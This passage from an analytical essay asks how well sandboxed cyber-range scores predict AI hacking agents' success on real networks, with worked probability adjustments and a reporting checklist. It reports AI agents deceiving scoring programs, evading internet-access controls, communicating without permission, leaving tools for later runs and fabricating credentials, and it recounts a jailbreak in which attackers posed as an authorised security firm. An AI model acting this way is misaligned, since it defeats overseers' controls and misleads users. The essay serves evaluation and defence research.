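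Developers have reported some of the trials that criminals and states don't publish. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic describes how a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The group got around the model's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests.

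Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check them. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had reported a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. These cases are the nearest thing to outcomes from a real threat model, but they include only attackers whom Anthropic caught, outsiders could check few of the details, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

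### The predictions one by one

The table sets the main predictions from the three older fields, and two assumptions that testers commonly make, against this record.

| Prediction or assumption | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A range without active defenders overstates success against a well-watched network | Cannot tell | No trial compared the same real target with and without defenders |
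| A small budget understates what an agent can do | Supports | Agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the attack on Hugging Face; Anthropic's incidents took 10 to 34 hours |
| Planted flaws make a range easier than a real network | Cannot tell | Agents found flaws that nobody had planted, but nobody counted their failures |
| Agents exploit faults in the test | Supports | OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the scoring program |
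| Habits from training environments appear outside them | Supports, but weakly | Similar behaviour became more common while OpenAI trained a related model |
| Recognising a test changes the score | Cannot tell | The evidence concerns willingness to attack, not ability |
| Agents look for people, suppliers and outside services that a range leaves out | Supports | They did so in AISI's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests |
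| Those outside paths raise an agent's success rate | Cannot tell | AISI's agents failed in their main attempts, and OpenAI's gained no score |
| Starting inside the network overstates what an outside attacker could do | Cannot tell | Agents broke into Hugging Face from outside, but nobody knows how often such attempts fail |
| A technical block keeps an agent within scope | Contradicts | OpenAI's agents got around the controls on their internet access |
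| Runs of a model with fixed parameters cannot affect one another | Contradicts | Agents left notes, accounts and tools for later runs |

The evidence on defenders is mixed. A maintainer and a member of the public stopped AISI's agent, and a passive range has nobody who could do that. At OpenAI, however, monitoring raised alerts long before anyone stopped the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and advised that the run could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they took the affected service offline and closed several openings. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI shut the agents down after another alert on 19 July.

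The strict test suggested earlier for estimating a firm's exposure ends the run at the first alarm. Under that rule, the agents would have failed about three weeks earlier than they did. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Both cases support treating the strict score as a lower limit. However, OpenAI's staff knew the activity came from their own test and might have reacted faster to a stranger.

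AISI's study of its cloud adds a smaller piece of evidence, because AISI's more advanced monitoring correctly flagged some of the agents' aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to assume other credentials. An agent's score on a copy of that network would therefore depend on whether an alarm ended the run. AISI doesn't report how quickly its staff would have responded if they hadn't known about the exercise.

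The evidence on learned habits resembles the evidence about flight 587. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and communicated without permission. Training then rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication developed from training in which agents were allowed to work together. This account is plausible, but OpenAI did not report training a similar model without those experiences to see whether it behaved better. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on.

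Two other distortions appeared that the older fields gave little reason to expect, and one is cooperation between runs. Testers normally put each agent in a separate sandbox and treat its result as one independent trial. But on OpenAI's message board, agents shared discoveries and assigned work to one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

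A score from isolated agents may understate what an attacker could do with hundreds of them working together. But if the agents have secretly shared what they know, the score overstates what each can do alone, and twelve successes in twelve runs may be one success that the other eleven runs copied. Wijk and colleagues are cautious about the first point because the agents also got in one another's way and never found a general way to deceive the scoring program. Giving some runs a shared message board and keeping the others fully isolated would show how much cooperation helps.

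The other distortion is that ranges can hide false reports. On a range, retrieving the hidden string proves that the attack worked, and the tester doesn't count the flaws that the agent wrongly reported. On real systems, people spent much of their time on such mistakes. Engineers had to remove them from AISI's code review, and the Chinese group had to check credentials that Claude had made up. Anyone who claims that a model would save attackers work should therefore count its false reports as well as its successes. The problem is smaller for an agent that attacks without help, because it soon learns that it was wrong when an attempt fails.

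Although the assumption about technical blocks was contradicted, testers shouldn't rely on instructions instead. ExploitGym's instructions clearly allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, and agents discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it. OpenAI's controls at least stopped some attempts, but its experience shows that testers should not record a path as absent just because a control is supposed to block it. Someone has to check the logs for traffic that got through, and checking during the run is safer. AISI noticed its own incident through general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began, and is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

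### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to have run the same agent on a cyber range and on a matched real network, so nobody can say how inaccurately a range test predicted any agent's performance on a real network. Mythos 5 broke into real systems, but only because a test had gone wrong, and its tasks and targets differed from those in a range test. ARTEMIS worked on a real network, but no one had built a matching range.

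AISI's cloud exercise came closest. The agents attacked a close copy of a working system, and AISI reports that the weaknesses they found also applied to the original, which it established without running an agent on the original. This confirms only that the flaws were real. The copy had no users at work, no real data to steal and no staff taken by surprise, so the exercise can't show how often an agent would have exploited those flaws unnoticed in the original.

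AISI could turn that exercise into a proper comparison. It could build a range from a written description of the staging copy, as a designer would for a company that does not allow access to its network, and then run the same agents on both with the same instructions and budget. If an agent succeeded in 60% of runs on the range and 30% on the copy, the difference would measure the effect of what the designer had failed to reproduce. The comparison would still not cover what the copy lacks, above all people who don't know that a test is under way.

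## Adjusting and reporting a sandbox score, with a worked example

Nobody has published a comparison between a range and a matched real network, so a tester can't look up how far to correct a score. The tester can still calculate how the answer changes under stated assumptions. For example, in AISI's tests on an undefended network, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 26% to 88%. AISI measured the 6 successes, but the chances of detection, the number of targets and the extra attack path in the calculations below are all assumptions.

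### Reading the logs before adjusting the score

Each of the six successes counts only if the agent did the intended task, and each of the four failures is evidence about the agent only if the test worked properly. The score doesn't show whether these conditions were met, so someone has to read the logs.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reviewed 13 models' work on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, looking for faults that had made the scores too low, and found them in 25 tasks. In some, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. On average, agents solved 20.8% of all the tasks in five out of five attempts, but 40.0% of the tasks without faults, which implies about 1.6% of the faulty ones. The higher score doesn't correct for faults that raised scores, because this part of the review didn't look for them.

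The researchers recommend deciding first what the review should establish, then checking that the logs contain the agent's full instructions. If an AI model reads the logs, people should check a sample of its labels. The reviewer should then compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents mostly try a shortcut in runs that fail anyway, the shortcut has done little to inflate the score.

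Suppose a reviewer of the ten runs finds that one success relied on a file the testers had left behind, and that one failure happened because a tool crashed. Without those two runs, the score is 5 out of 8 (63%). A reviewer who read only the successes would have reported 5 out of 9 (56%), and one who read only the failures would have reported 6 out of 9 (67%). Choosing which logs to read can move the score by 11 points. The tester should fix both faults and repeat the two runs.

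The researchers argue that reading a few logs closely teaches more than extra runs would, and for a test like this one they are probably right. Ten more runs would narrow the interval, but the leftover file would be in all of them. One objection is that log review is expensive and depends on AI judges that make mistakes, so the money might be better spent on more runs. The researchers reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task.

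### From 60% to 2%

The logs can't show what a defender would have done. If defenders have the same chance *d* of expelling the agent at each of the 32 steps, its success rate is 0.6 × (1 − *d*)<sup>32</sup>, by the earlier formula for passive ranges.

| Assumed chance of expulsion at each step | Success rate against one target | Same, using the 95% interval for the measured score | At least one success against 20 independent targets |
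|---|---|---|---|
| None, as tested | 60% | 26–88% | Almost certain |
| 2% | 31% | 14–46% | Almost certain |
| 5% | 12% | 5–17% | 92% |
| 10% | 2% | 1–3% | 34% |

The uncertainty due to chance spans a factor of about three within each row, while the success rate falls by a factor of 15 from the 2% row to the 10% row.

There is little evidence for choosing a row. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise their results as attacker success of 41–100% without AI defenders and 0–55% with them, and even that wide range leaves out the company network where the small defender made no difference. Alerting systems can also differ on a single network, as they did on AISI's cloud platform. So *d* depends on the target as well as the agent, and a tester who quotes a value has to say which kind of target it describes.

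Besides unchanged behaviour and a fixed route, the formula assumes that expulsion ends the attack for good. If the agent can return and each attempt is independent, three attempts raise its chance of succeeding at least once in the 5% case from 12% to 31%. Real attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since the firm might close the route after the first one.

Finally, the formula assumes that the steps are independent. This assumption can fail if, for example, the chance of expulsion differs between firms. Suppose that monitoring never works at half the firms in the threat model, and that the other half have a 10% chance of expelling the agent at each step. The average chance per step is still 5%, but the average success rate is 31% instead of 12%, because the agent still succeeds 60% of the time at the firms where monitoring never works.

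The chance of expulsion may also differ between the steps of one attack, which causes the opposite error: using the average overstates the agent's success. If 30 steps carry no risk and the other two each carry a 50% chance of expulsion, the average is about 3% per step and the agent succeeds 15% of the time. If all 32 steps carried that average risk, it would succeed 22% of the time. A security analyst can use the logs to mark the steps that would have been easy to detect on a monitored network.

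### Twenty targets and another way in

A criminal gang may not care which company it robs. In the 5% case, the agent fails against any one target about 88% of the time, but if it attacks 20 targets, it fails against all of them only about 8% of the time (0.88 multiplied by itself 20 times), which leaves about a 92% chance of at least one success. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 20 runs would cost about $3,400, which a gang could easily afford.

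The 92% assumes that the gang already has a foothold in all 20 networks, as the agent had on the range. If the gang instead has an independent 30% chance of getting one at each company, the chance of at least one success falls to 51%. The calculation also assumes that the gang can use the model without its safeguards. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) kept that question separate by asking experts how likely an attacker was to succeed *given* access to the model's capabilities. A tester can do the same, as long as the report states that condition alongside the number.

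Correlation between targets matters more here than anywhere else in the example. If all 20 companies use the same security provider, and whatever defeats it at one company defeats it at all of them, the chance of at least one success is 12%, the same as for a single target. But if the agent succeeds, it robs all 20. The expected number of robberies is 2.3 with or without this correlation, so correlation makes a bad outcome rarer but much worse. Such correlation could become common if companies hand their defence to AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses.

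A tester's uncertainty can create the same correlation. Suppose the tester thinks *d* is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, and that the same value applies to all 20 companies. The chance of at least one success is then 67%, halfway between near certainty and 34%. Averaging the two success rates first, which gives 17%, and then treating the companies as independent would wrongly give 97%.

The range also leaves out attack paths. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of persuading a help desk by phone to reset the password of someone who can open the protected database. If defenders have a 10% chance of expelling the agent at each step, this second route raises its success rate from 2% to about 12%, since it now fails only if both routes fail (0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88). Whether the two routes are independent hardly matters, because the total must lie between 10%, the chance for the help desk alone, and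 about 12%, the sum of the two. The result does depend on a successful call leading all the way to the database, and on a failed call not alerting the defenders.

The same path adds much less when the defence is weak. With a 2% chance of expulsion, it raises success only from 31% to 38%. A missing path therefore matters most when the defenders have nearly closed the main one, so a designer who adds better defenders to a range should also recheck what the range excludes.

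### Four forms of claim

Thompson warned that no accurate adjustment is known. This applies to the 12% in the table as much as to the navy's 70%, so a tester shouldn't report 12% as the agent's real success rate, but can state the result in other ways.

How much a claim's wording matters depends on what actions the claim can trigger. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies define capability thresholds and prescribe stronger security and limits on deployment when a model approaches one. Reid and colleagues, following an international standard for risk management, separate analysing a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. The tester does the analysis, and a developer's board or a regulator makes the decision. If the tester's claim is in the wrong form, it can settle that decision without the board or regulator noticing.

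AISI states its conclusions with the conditions under which they hold. It concluded that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks that the model already had access to. It also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to those in AISI's test set.

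A bounded statement needs the least evidence beyond the test. A few genuine successes are enough to show that the agent can do the task, and the statement needs no assumption about *d*. It still depends on one inference, that real small networks have weaknesses like the ones on the range. But it is of little use to a company that monitors its network, and readers may take "at least" to mean that the score is a minimum everywhere.

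The tester could report **a range** of success rates. The agent would succeed against a monitored network between 2% and 31% of the time if its chance of expulsion at each step is between 2% and 10%. Allowing for random variation as well widens the range to between 1% and 46%. Reporting a range shows how much the result depends on the defenders and lets critics dispute a particular assumption.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its main argument for publishing numbers. Its nine models of cyberattacks each combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated, before and after a discussion, how the factors in one model would change with AI's scores on two hacking benchmarks. They disagreed far more about quantities, such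 as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. This suggests that the worked example's assumption of 20 targets is less reliable than its assumed chance of expulsion.

Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The same caution applies to any such range, because it looks like a confidence interval but its ends are assumptions somebody chose, and a busy reader will probably remember the middle. A range is most useful when the decision would be the same at both ends. Thompson similarly writes that some conclusions about tactics are clear enough to hold even if the data were off by 30%. Suppose a regulator would require safeguards whenever a gang with access to 20 companies had at least a one-in-four chance of robbing one. Both ends then lead to the same decision, since even the 10% case gives 34%, provided the companies are roughly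 independent. If they all share one provider, the figure is 2%, so the regulator needs to know about the provider before deciding.

Engineers often allow for unknown errors with a fixed margin called a **safety factor**. Aviation rules generally require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service, and the fin of flight 587 held until the load was about twice that maximum. A developer could decide to add safeguards when an agent's success rate in the sandbox reaches half the rate the developer considers dangerous. This method is simple, and a developer that sets the factor in advance can't choose a smaller one after seeing the score.

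Aircraft designers can load a real wing until it breaks to see whether their margin was enough. Sandbox testers have no comparable test, so a factor of two is only a guess. Multiplying also leaves a score of zero unchanged, even though an agent that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 31%, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval.

It makes more sense to put the margin into the test conditions, for example by giving the agent twice the tokens that the attacker in the threat model could afford. A margin can also allow for the age of a result. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2.4 in six months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, so even a margin of 2.4 would have been too small.

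A tester can also **make no claim**, as AISI did when it declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. This is right when log review has undermined the score, or when nobody has any evidence about the opponent. But a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and may treat the tester's silence as reassurance. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, invokes the precautionary principle for serious risks when there isn't yet enough data to assess them fully. A tester who makes no claim should therefore say that the question remains open, and name the experiment that would help to answer it.

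A report of the 6-in-10 result should begin with the bounded statement, because it is the only one of these claims about real networks that needs no assumption about defenders. If the decision concerns monitored companies, the tester can add the range, with its assumptions in the same sentence. This is compatible with Thompson's warning, because a range stated that way is not a prediction of the real success rate.

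### A reporting checklist

Readers need eight pieces of information to judge what a sandbox result supports. The last column gives invented entries for a test like The Last Ones.

| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that the test should inform | Whether to release the model without extra safeguards against hacking |
| Threat model | Who attacks what, and with what access | A criminal with unrestricted use of the model and a foothold in a small company's network |
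| Exclusions | Missing or forbidden attack paths, and the reason | No staff, suppliers or internet, to protect outsiders |
| Opponent | Who defends, and what happens after an alarm | Nobody defends; alarms have no effect |
| Budget | Tokens, time and tools, and whether scores were still rising at the limit | 100 million tokens per run; scores still rising |
| Resets | What the testers restored or gave away | Testers rebuilt the network before each run and gave no help during it |
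| Log review | Which runs someone read, what they looked for and what they found | Two people checked all ten runs with AI help and found no invalid ones |
| Direction of each known error | Whether it makes the score too high or too low, for which target, and why | No defenders: too high for monitored companies. Token limit: too low for a richer attacker |

The budget belongs on the list because a score can depend on it as much as on the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code as requiring tests that match the capabilities of potential misusers, for example by adjusting how much computation the model may use. A tester can't show that a budget meets this requirement without stating who the misuser is, so the budget entry has to match the threat model entry.

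The last row needs reasons as well as directions. Thompson tells readers of exercise reports to be suspicious of "conclusions" that come without an argument. He also describes analysts who, under time pressure, look only for evidence that supports their hypothesis. If every error on the list points the same way, this may be why, and a reader should ask who filled in the list.

### A sound sentence and an unsound one

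A tester could justifiably write: "The model started inside a simulated company network that nobody defended. In 6 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, it completed a 32-step data theft. It is therefore at least capable of attacking small, vulnerable, undefended networks once it has access."

The results don't support the claim that the model has a 60% chance of breaking into a company's network. The testers had put the model inside the network, so it didn't break in. The test covered one simulated network without defenders, so it can't represent companies in general. Even for that network, the ten runs are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

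The 12% comes from an assumed chance of expulsion, so replacing the 60% with it would make the sentence more cautious but no better supported. The tester can report the 12% only together with that assumption: "If defenders had an independent 5% chance of expelling the model at each step, and nothing else changed, we would expect it to succeed about 12% of the time."
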